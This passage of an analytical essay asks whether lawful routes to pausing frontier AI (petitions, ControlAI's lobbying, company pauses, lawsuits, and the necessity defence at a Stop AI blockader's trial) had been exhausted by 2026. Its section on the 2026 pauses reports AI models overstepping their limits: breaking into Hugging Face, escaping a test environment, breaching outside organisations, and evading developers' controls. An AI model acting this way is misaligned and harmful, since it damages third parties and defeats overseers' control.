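The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, so most of the signatures came early. Eleven months after the launch, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence, which were still in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The statement may have shown the two politicians that the idea had respectable support, but much else had happened by then, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

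*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was signed by people inside the AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

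The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count of signatures by employer, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn and therefore rough:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. They could do so because it did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the letter's drafters of "softpedaling". He thinks better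 security and oversight would not help against a self-improving superintelligence, and that recommending them makes the problem look ordinary. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and was needed to get so many important people to sign.

Both of them may be right. When the Future of Life Institute demanded a halt, it collected tens of thousands of signatures, but few from the leaders of the most advanced laboratories. Those leaders signed when the text did not yet require anything of them. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that people in the industry are worried, but only weak evidence that they would accept a pause. A few employees went further on their own behalf, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill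 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI asks legislators for a meeting, explains the risk of extinction without softening it, and then asks them to sign a public statement. It began doing this in Britain in December 2024 with about three people and no parliamentary contacts. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, assesses the results. It comes from members of a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose, and much of its data comes from ControlAI. The number of signatories is easy to check because the names are public, but the praise should be discounted somewhat.

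By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, so ControlAI could not expect the same rate from the whole of Parliament. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that legislators will not listen.

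Email was much less effective than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages to politicians, and the group credits them with five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature. A protester whose email to her representative went unanswered would have learned very little about whether lobbying works.

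The 125 signatories agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Many supporters of a ban share that belief about superintelligence, but the signatories asked for safety rules and did not commit themselves to a ban.

ControlAI has since turned some of this support into parliamentary business. The House of Lords held two debates. Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks* records that in one of them a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

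On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons cautions in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that backbench bills without government support very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined to back this one but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

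ControlAI's teams abroad are even smaller. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held a series of hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices, about one in six congressional offices. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, put the total across all countries at 279 lawmakers by March 2026. This work had not yet led to a law in any country.

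The most useful comparison in lgonza's assessment for judging ControlAI's 21 months without a law is the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in May 2005 and won the world's first binding national climate law in November 2008. That took three and a half years, with well over 100 staff, about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and a public that already accepted the problem. If ControlAI matched that pace, it would have its law in June 2028. Kaufmyn's forecast of one to three years, counted from the blockade, ends in February 2028, so even a repeat of one of the most successful campaigns in recent British politics would finish slightly too late for her. It would be soon enough for most people with longer forecasts.

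According to lgonza, when ControlAI began, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Leahy still maintains that "most people I talk to in Congress have not heard about these issues". He is a lobbyist, so he has an interest in saying that the cause needs lobbying, but ControlAI's results in Britain support him. If he is right, most legislators had not met anyone making the protesters' demands by the time of the blockade in February 2025, so they had not refused or ignored them.

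### Access and money

The companies were lobbying too, and they mostly went to ministers, who have more power than backbenchers. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, British transparency records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies. ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry combined had 28.

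The comparison is a little unfair, as lgonza concedes, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet large employers. But a minister who hears from industry about nine times as often as from everyone else will know the case against regulation much better than the case for it. This imbalance helps explain why support among backbenchers has not yet persuaded the government.

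OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported more than $24 million. Two or three people briefing congressional offices cannot match that spending, but some safety campaigners also have money. The Future of Life Institute announced a multimillion-dollar national advertising campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and Public First says it outspent Leading the Future in the midterm elections.

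Unequal funding makes a lawful channel slower and less reliable but does not close it. The best evidence that the channel stays open is how little ControlAI spent to get its signatures. A campaign that persuades half the legislators it meets is short of staff and time, and a supporter could help with both. Even somebody who thought petitions were useless could have joined such a campaign instead of sitting in a doorway.

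### Small marches and a worried majority

Lawful street protest against AI has been tiny compared with other movements. Several dozen people joined PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind in London in June 2025. Trazzi's march in San Francisco, with more than 200 people, was large for the cause, and the October 2026 walkout was notable for how many places it reached. By contrast, the organisation behind a British pledge on Palestine could draw on London marches of more than 300,000 people.

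On the "tried everything" reading, these numbers show that lawful channels have not been exhausted, since nobody has tried a mass march against AI. On the other reading, a group of 20 need not have organized a mass march, but it matters whether the public was ready to join a larger protest, which depends on public opinion.

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, with job losses among their main worries, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026) ("The White House asks AI companies in return"). Pew has asked much the same question for years and got 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025, so concern has hardly changed while the models have improved greatly. The question does not mention superintelligence or any policy.

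The results of the Future of Life Institute's own survey are closer to the protesters' demands. The survey polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Only 5% supported the status quo, which the Institute described as fast, unregulated development, and 73% wanted robust regulation. In the most quoted result, 64% felt that superhuman AI should not be developed "until it is proven" safe and controllable (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*).

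A random sample of 2,000 people has a sampling error of only about two percentage points. The wording is a much larger source of doubt. Few people would say that a medicine or an aeroplane should go on sale before anyone had proved it safe, and respondents who applied the same principle to AI did not have to weigh it against lost growth or a Chinese lead. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, further overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people with no opinion.

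Since 64% of the public lean towards the campaigners' position, the public is not immovable in Rawls's sense, though it may be apathetic. Sixty-four percent of American adults is about 170 million people, yet the Statement on Superintelligence had 71,390 signatures worldwide after nine months. Most people who agree with the statement have probably never heard of it, rather than heard the appeal and ignored it.

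### Why the companies paused in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the companies did some of what petitioners had been asking for since 2023. They stopped training certain models for a time, held one back from release, and called for a slower pace. If the petitions caused this, lawful pressure on companies works faster than any legislature. The order of events suggests a different main cause:

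| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some frontier training |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI stops training its most capable models |
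| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

The companies themselves gave the incidents as their reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the August pause to the model that escaped its test environment. Anthropic, which had found that its models had breached three outside organisations, described its measures as improvements to alignment and security. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him the industry must slow down, and that he feared a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

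OpenAI's own explanation for the September pause is not enough evidence, because a company might prefer to credit its own vigilance rather than admit to giving in to campaigners. But the way the pause ended supports that explanation. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, cut off internet access and restarted. The Tribune reported the restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A company answering the Statement on Superintelligence would have waited for scientific consensus and public consent, but OpenAI restarted once its engineers had finished this security work.

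In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause, and no company paused. In 2026 the companies paused within weeks of serious incidents. Petitions were evidently not enough on their own, but this comparison does not show whether the incidents would have been enough without them.

Campaigners might still deserve part of the credit. According to Nolan, OpenAI had pledged in its safety policy to halt development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, and several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have met that threshold. Companies wrote such policies partly because researchers and governments had pressed them to. Years of warnings may also have taught executives to see the break-in as a sign of worse to come rather than as an expensive bug. And the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had influence that outsiders lack, because their employers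 need them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that September, accusing both his company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But the letter came a week after the break-in, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum behind it to the summer's unsettling leaps in capability. The same shock may have produced both the letter and the pauses.

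This evidence supports blockades no better than it supports petitions. No company mentioned the blockaders as a reason for pausing. Anyone who credited blockades with the pauses would find causation as hard to show as a petitioner would, and would have fewer signatures to cite.

The pauses answer the objection that a longer halt cannot be done, since OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and stayed in business. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for months while its rivals carried on, which the demand for a pause requires.

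### Refused, ignored or passed on

An appeal has been heard if someone with the power to grant it gives an answer that deals with the demand. The answers to the main appeals varied a good deal:

| Appeal | Made to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories, then governments | No pause and no moratorium |
| Parliamentary questions, late 2025 | British ministers | A general reply, repeated |
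| Superintelligence bill, September 2026 | British government | Refused, with narrower measures under study |
| Amodei's call for a slower pace, September 2026 | Rival companies and the US government | Rivals agreed in public, and Trump refused |

Trump quickly and openly rejected the call for a slowdown. The day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His replies show that he had heard the warnings. Unlike an unanswered petition, they also gave campaigners a reason they can try to answer, the American lead over China, for instance by showing that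 China would accept limits too.

The reactions that September were also oddly circular. On the 4th, lawmakers who wrote three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing their work, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei in turn asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety without being prosecuted as a cartel. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that a company which thinks its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced to. Trump's adviser David Sacks was ruder, telling the companies in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

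Sacks and Kratsios were right that a company may halt its own work, but doing so does not stop its rivals, which is the problem the companies had raised. The government is also more involved than their answers imply, and the administration already had ways to hold back a model. Nolan reports that earlier in 2026, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another.

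State legislators, executives and the White House had all discussed the request, and each thought someone else should act on it. For someone who wants a pause, this is more discouraging than a plain refusal. A blockader could reasonably argue that more letters to any of them would get the same response. That argument does not extend to Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson had said only that AI legislation could not be rushed, and the committees were about to change hands.

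How many refusals make another appeal pointless? Suppose a campaigner starts with no idea of her chances and treats every probability of success from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. A standard result, Laplace's rule of succession, then puts the chance that her next appeal succeeds at 1/(n + 2) after n refusals:

| Refusals so far | Chance that the next appeal succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 25% |
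| 4 | 17% |
| 9 | 9% |

If 10% is the lowest chance of success worth taking, a campaigner should ask nine times before giving up. At one serious campaign a year, that would take nine years, far longer than Kaufmyn thought she had. The starting estimate is generous for a demand as large as a worldwide ban, and a campaigner with a lower one would stop sooner.

The rule's main weakness is that it also treats every appeal as alike. Asking the same minister the same thing three times in a month is closer to one appeal than to three. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes two British ministers' replies to similar questions about superintelligence. In the first, on 12 November 2025, the minister wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty", but that its possible development "must be taken seriously". Three weeks later, a different minister opened his reply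 with the same sentence. Nothing had changed in between, so a third question in December would probably have received it again.

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Britain had a new government, and more than 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. Ministers still refused the ban, but they were now interested in something narrower. So whether the officials, the evidence or the support behind the demand have changed matters more than the number of past refusals. Sobel sees the next opportunity in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20. Writing for PoliticsHome, he urged the government to make AI safety part of its presidency.

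## The trial of an OpenAI blockader and the legal test of necessity

Prosecutors charged three Stop AI members, Wynd Kaufmyn, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, over the OpenAI blockades. KQED reported that all three readily admitted obstructing the company's business. They tried to use the case to publicise their cause, since a criminal court, unlike a minister who receives a petition, has to reach a decision. In a statement, the group promised that "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI for the first time in history.

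Kaufmyn also pleaded necessity, which excuses an offence if the defendant committed it to prevent a greater harm and had no adequate legal alternative. If the judge allowed the plea, jurors would have to consider whether a blockader had lawful options left. A jury's acquittal sets no precedent, and the police could still have removed the next blockade. Some of the group's organisers were therefore too optimistic in 2024 when they hoped that winning such a case would leave them legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors.

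### The case against Kaufmyn

The San Francisco District Attorney charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She pleaded not guilty. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, wanted Sam Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, and in November 2025 a member of the defence team served him a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Altman's lawyers objected, and a court quashed the subpoena in December. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it, according to Gazetteer SF, but no news report mentions Altman testifying.

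The defence called Stuart Russell. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that he argued companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI. As a computer scientist, Russell could tell the jury how serious the danger was, but the jury would have needed other evidence to judge whether legislation or a lawsuit might work. The prosecution had simpler evidence about alternatives, since police had offered the protesters the public sidewalk a few feet away and they had refused to move.

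The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts in June 2026. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues", Mishaan told Gazetteer SF. The dismissal does not support the necessity plea, because a judge can find that a charge conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech and assembly without accepting that the defendant had to break the law.

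Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. She received 14 days, had to serve seven of them, and began her sentence on 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. News coverage mentions no appeal against the conviction, and California normally allows only 30 days to appeal in a misdemeanour case. An appeal would matter because appeal judges, unlike juries, explain their decisions in writing.

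### Six things to prove

*DxE Amicus Brief*, a brief in an animal rights case, quotes California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403. One requirement is that the defendant "had no adequate legal alternative". The defendant must prove all six elements of the defense, according to an appeal opinion quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for a defense of necessity*. She has to show only that each element is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the prosecution's.

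| What the defendant must prove | How Kaufmyn's case looks |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Weak: the group planned the protest, and she put the danger one to three years away |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Weak: she could have protested on the sidewalk or supported legislation |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Strong |
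| She actually believed that the act was necessary | Strong |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Weak: Russell could support the danger, but hardly the usefulness of the chain |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Strong |

Whether an alternative is adequate depends on what the defendant was trying to do. If Kaufmyn wanted to warn the public, she could have done so from the sidewalk, though perhaps less dramatically. If she wanted to stop OpenAI from working, protesting on the sidewalk would not have achieved that, but chaining the door of a closed office would have done little to achieve it either. Her best argument would have been that arrests attract public attention, but that is hard to reconcile with an emergency defence because publicity takes time to change anything.

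Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* summarises a 1998 California case about a homeless man who broke a local ordinance by sleeping in a park. An appeal court held that he was entitled to a jury instruction on necessity, because lack of sleep is arguably a significant evil and he could not afford anywhere legal to sleep. The court did not require him to have campaigned for more shelters first. This resembles the "no reasonable alternative" reading, but the harm was certain and only hours away, and sleeping in the park prevented it.

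Protesters have had less success with the necessity defence. In *People v. Weber*, a California court required an emergency, a threat of physical harm and the absence of any legal course of action. It feared that a looser rule would let hungry people pillage markets. Another appeal opinion, quoted by Alexi, warns against excusing crimes committed to prevent "some future, necessarily speculative threat to life". Sceptics see the threat of extinction from AI in much the same way, so the quotation would be useful to a prosecutor.

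In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal refused the necessity defence to demonstrators at an abortion clinic. People may not plead necessity for interfering with someone else's constitutional right, and the US Supreme Court still recognised a right to abortion at the time. The decision does not directly cover a blockade of OpenAI unless the company can show that the protesters interfered with its own constitutional rights. Philosophers who want to treat clinic blockaders and OpenAI blockaders differently therefore need a reason other than the court's.

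The most relevant California decision came weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, had led activists onto two poultry farms to expose conditions and remove birds. On 30 April 2026 the appeal court whose district includes San Francisco rejected his necessity defence as a matter of law. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* gives two reasons. The activists had prepared well in advance, hiring a veterinarian, consulting lawyers and training volunteers, so they were not reacting to an emergency. California law also lets a private person complain to officials about animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that Hsiung had done so.

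Both reasons weaken Stop AI's case, though the one about the complaint procedure applies less closely. Its members brought a chain and a padlock to a protest they had planned, and they had been blocking OpenAI's doors since October 2024. But officials who receive a complaint about cruelty on a farm can go there and enforce an existing law. In February 2025 no California law on frontier AI gave an official comparable power over OpenAI's research, so a protester could argue that a complaint would have been useless.

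### Whether the jury considered necessity

Several press reports state that the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence. IBTimes UK reported this itself, while NDTV quoted the AI researcher David Krueger saying it. Krueger supports Kaufmyn, and Stop AI describes his nonprofit as loosely affiliated with the group. Neither he nor the news outlets said whether Begert had told the jurors they could acquit her on this ground. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity.

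According to LexPlug's *People v. Miceli*, a summary of a California appeal decision, a defendant must produce substantial evidence that she had no adequate legal alternative and that her belief was objectively reasonable before a judge has to give the necessity instruction. When the trial opened, Kaufmyn was still saying "if we get the necessity defense". She thought the defense might make the trial last ten days.

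Russell's appearance is some evidence that the judge allowed the necessity defense, since expertise on the dangers of AI has little bearing on whether somebody chained a door. But judges sometimes hear expert testimony and then refuse to instruct the jury on necessity. The Stranger (2016) described this happening in Washington State at the trial of the Delta 5, five climate protesters who had blocked an oil train. The jurors heard a doctor testify about the health effects of moving oil by rail, but the judge then ruled that they could not consider necessity.

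The Hsiung decision suggests another possible reason for calling Russell. Although the court rejected Hsiung's necessity defence, it held that he should have been allowed to argue that he sincerely but wrongly believed necessity made his trespass lawful. Such a belief can be a defence to trespass with intent to interfere with a business, and the jury convicted Kaufmyn of that offence, among others. Russell's evidence might have helped show that she sincerely believed in the danger. However, Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, and there is no report that Kaufmyn had anything similar.

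It is therefore uncertain whether the jury received the necessity instruction, and only the court's record of its instructions could settle this. If the jurors did not receive it, they did not decide whether the defendant had lawful alternatives. In that case, the judge would have found the defendant's evidence insufficient, possibly because there was no emergency.

Even if the jury did receive the instruction, the verdict is weak evidence of whether jurors thought Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives. They returned only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count, and she would lose the defence if she failed to prove any one of its six elements. Jurors did not have to agree on a reason, so some might have thought that legislation was a good alternative while others doubted that AI was dangerous or noticed that the office was closed.

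### Four courts on lawful alternatives

American courts disagree about whether political action always counts as a legal alternative. The federal appeals court for the western states gave the strictest answer in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Protesters had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and disrupted its work because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The judges called this indirect civil disobedience, since the protesters had no objection to the laws they broke, and held that necessity can never excuse it.

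One reason the judges gave in *Schoon* was that Congress can always change a policy, so people can always petition it, however unlikely it is to listen. This is stricter than the "tried everything" reading, under which a protester who has petitioned Congress and failed has exhausted that option. Under *Schoon* she can always petition again, so she can never reach the point of last resort, a result Brownlee thinks absurd as a moral rule.

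The *Schoon* decision makes more sense as a rule for courts. If a Tucson jury could acquit defendants because it disliked American policy in El Salvador, it would be second-guessing a decision that belonged to elected politicians. Stop AI could answer that Congress had not decided anything about superintelligence, so a jury would not be overruling it. A prosecutor would reply that Congress could restrict AI whenever it chose, and that the judges in *Schoon* considered the possibility of congressional action enough to defeat a necessity defense. The decision does not bind California's courts when they apply state law.

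Washington State's Court of Appeals took the opposite view in *State v. Ward* (2019). Ken Ward, a climate activist, had broken into a pipeline facility in 2016 and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil from Canada. The trial judge would not let him argue necessity. The appeals court overturned his burglary conviction because he had a right to put the defence to a jury. Ward had offered evidence that he had worked on environmental issues for decades and that most of his efforts had achieved little.

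Washington law requires the defendant to have had no "reasonable legal alternative". Its courts have said that a defendant can show this by having tried the alternative, having had no time to try it, or pointing to a history of futile attempts. This test is close to the "no reasonable alternative" reading, with past attempts serving as useful evidence. Ward did not have to try everything, but his long record of failed attempts made it plausible that trying again would fail.

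The state's Supreme Court confirmed this approach in 2021, in a case usually called *Haskell*. George Taylor, a pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains. A lower appeal court had reasoned, much as in *Schoon*, that people always have reasonable legal alternatives to breaking a valid law. The Supreme Court disagreed and let Taylor present his necessity defence, because he had offered enough evidence that lawful means had not worked. The rulings allowed Ward and Taylor to argue before a jury that lawful politics had failed, but did not establish that it had.

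Protesters had a more complete victory in Boston in March 2018. Thirteen people had sat down at the construction site of a gas pipeline. Prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, similar to traffic tickets, so there would be no jury. After the defendants explained themselves, Judge Mary Ann Driscoll found them not responsible by reason of necessity. She must have thought they lacked a legal alternative, but she issued no written opinion explaining why. A trial judge's finding on a minor infraction binds no other court, and the company had already finished the pipeline.

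| Case | Treatment of lawful politics | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Schoon* (federal, 1991) | Always an alternative, even if hopeless | Stricter than "tried everything" |
| *Ward* (Washington, 2019) | A jury may find that it has failed | "No reasonable alternative" |
| *Haskell* (Washington, 2021) | The same, now binding throughout the state | "No reasonable alternative" |
| Boston pipeline (2018) | The judge accepted necessity without a written explanation | Probably "no reasonable alternative" |
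| Hsiung (California, 2026) | An unused complaint procedure counts against the defendant | Partly "tried everything" |

A protester can also win the right to argue necessity but never get to use it. Legal Newsline reported that in 2018 a Minnesota appeal court let stand a decision allowing the defence for two activists who had cut a lock and shut an oil pipeline. At their trial that October, the judge acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved damage to the pipeline, so the jury never considered necessity.

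Kaufmyn would have had a better chance of putting her argument to a jury if she had chained a door in Seattle, but she would still have needed evidence like Ward's. Stop AI was less than a year old at the time of the blockade, so it had no long record of lawful campaigning. She could have cited other advocates' defeats, especially the veto of SB 1047, but a prosecutor would have told the jury that the bill's author had already introduced another bill.

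### Lawsuits and regulators

Courts that reject necessity often tell protesters to use the legal system. The most famous attempt to do so against an AI company was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying a promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk said that he would appeal.

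The case did not test whether a court would restrain dangerous AI. Musk's lawyers had also called Russell as an expert, but Gonzalez Rogers would not let him describe scenarios of human extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She limited him to risks she had found credible. Her ruling suggests that arguments about extinction may be hard to raise in a civil court, although she was deciding what was relevant to a dispute over a charity's promises. A win for Musk might have changed who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, but other companies would have carried on as before.

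State attorneys general made more progress on the same subject without a trial. They supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional company. Both were already looking into the plan when Stop AI chained the doors in February 2025. Nonprofits, former employees and Musk had urged them to intervene. That May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. Musk's lawyers dismissed the change as "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*.

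In October 2025 the two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can order the company not to release a model. This power, which lawful pressure secured eight months after the blockade, resembles SB 1047's ban on release but applies to only one company.

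The committee's power depends on its members' willingness to use it. After the Musk trial, Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit boards had the same members except for one person, and said the nonprofit was unlikely ever to overrule the company. The committee's power also applies mainly to model releases, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of an unreleased model. The conditions are a modest success for someone who wants safety rules, but they do nothing to stop OpenAI from pursuing superintelligence, which remains part of its plan.

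The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is another possible channel. On 30 September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Federal law lets the FTC act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it, so the agency can act before the harm occurs. In earlier privacy cases it has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. Anyone may file a complaint, but complainants cannot force the agency to act. Trump, who appoints its commissioners, also opposes slowing AI down.

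### Who can sue over a future catastrophe

A private person who wants to sue needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute that the law recognises. In federal court, she must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury counts only if it is certainly impending or the risk of it is substantial. Although human extinction would injure everyone, a judge who regards it as speculative will say that no injury has occurred yet. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue before such a disaster happened.

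A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if she has lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this requirement if it has diverted staff and money from its other work to respond to the practice. The attorney general does not have to show any loss, which is one reason Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 was easier to bring than a private citizen's would have been.

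On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They allege that they had to divert resources to deal with the harms of each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, writes that they want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit. They also want the judge to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own.

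This amounts to asking a court for a pause. Hetzscholdt thinks the complaint contains strong evidence that AI systems evade their developers' controls, but he expects the plaintiffs to find it much harder to show that the law lets a judge halt a whole field of technology. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, although people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour they cannot predict with certainty. The plaintiffs could reply that AI systems, unlike aircraft, can hack into other companies.

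Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders, and one group wants to prevent companies from slowing down together:

| Plaintiff | What it wants from the court | Closest demand | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Safety rules | Request pending since September |
| Eight states | Penalties, and no self-improving OpenAI models unless they are aligned with human values | Safety rules, with a conditional ban on one line of research | Filed in October |
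| Four nonprofits | No models more capable than those of 12 November | Pause | Just filed |
| Paying AI subscribers | No agreement between rivals to slow down | Against a joint pause | Filed in September |

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the state cases, which also concern harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. Because these injuries have already happened, the states can ask for limits on future models without relying entirely on predictions. Supporters of safety rules have more reason to be hopeful about these suits than about one based only on the risk of extinction.

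The subscribers' suit shows how badly the rules on standing fit this dispute. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four customers accuse the companies of breaking competition law when their leaders publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The customers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They claim that their subscriptions would be worth less, a kind of financial loss that courts routinely handle. It may therefore be easier for a chatbot subscriber to sue over a slowdown than for someone who fears extinction to sue for one.

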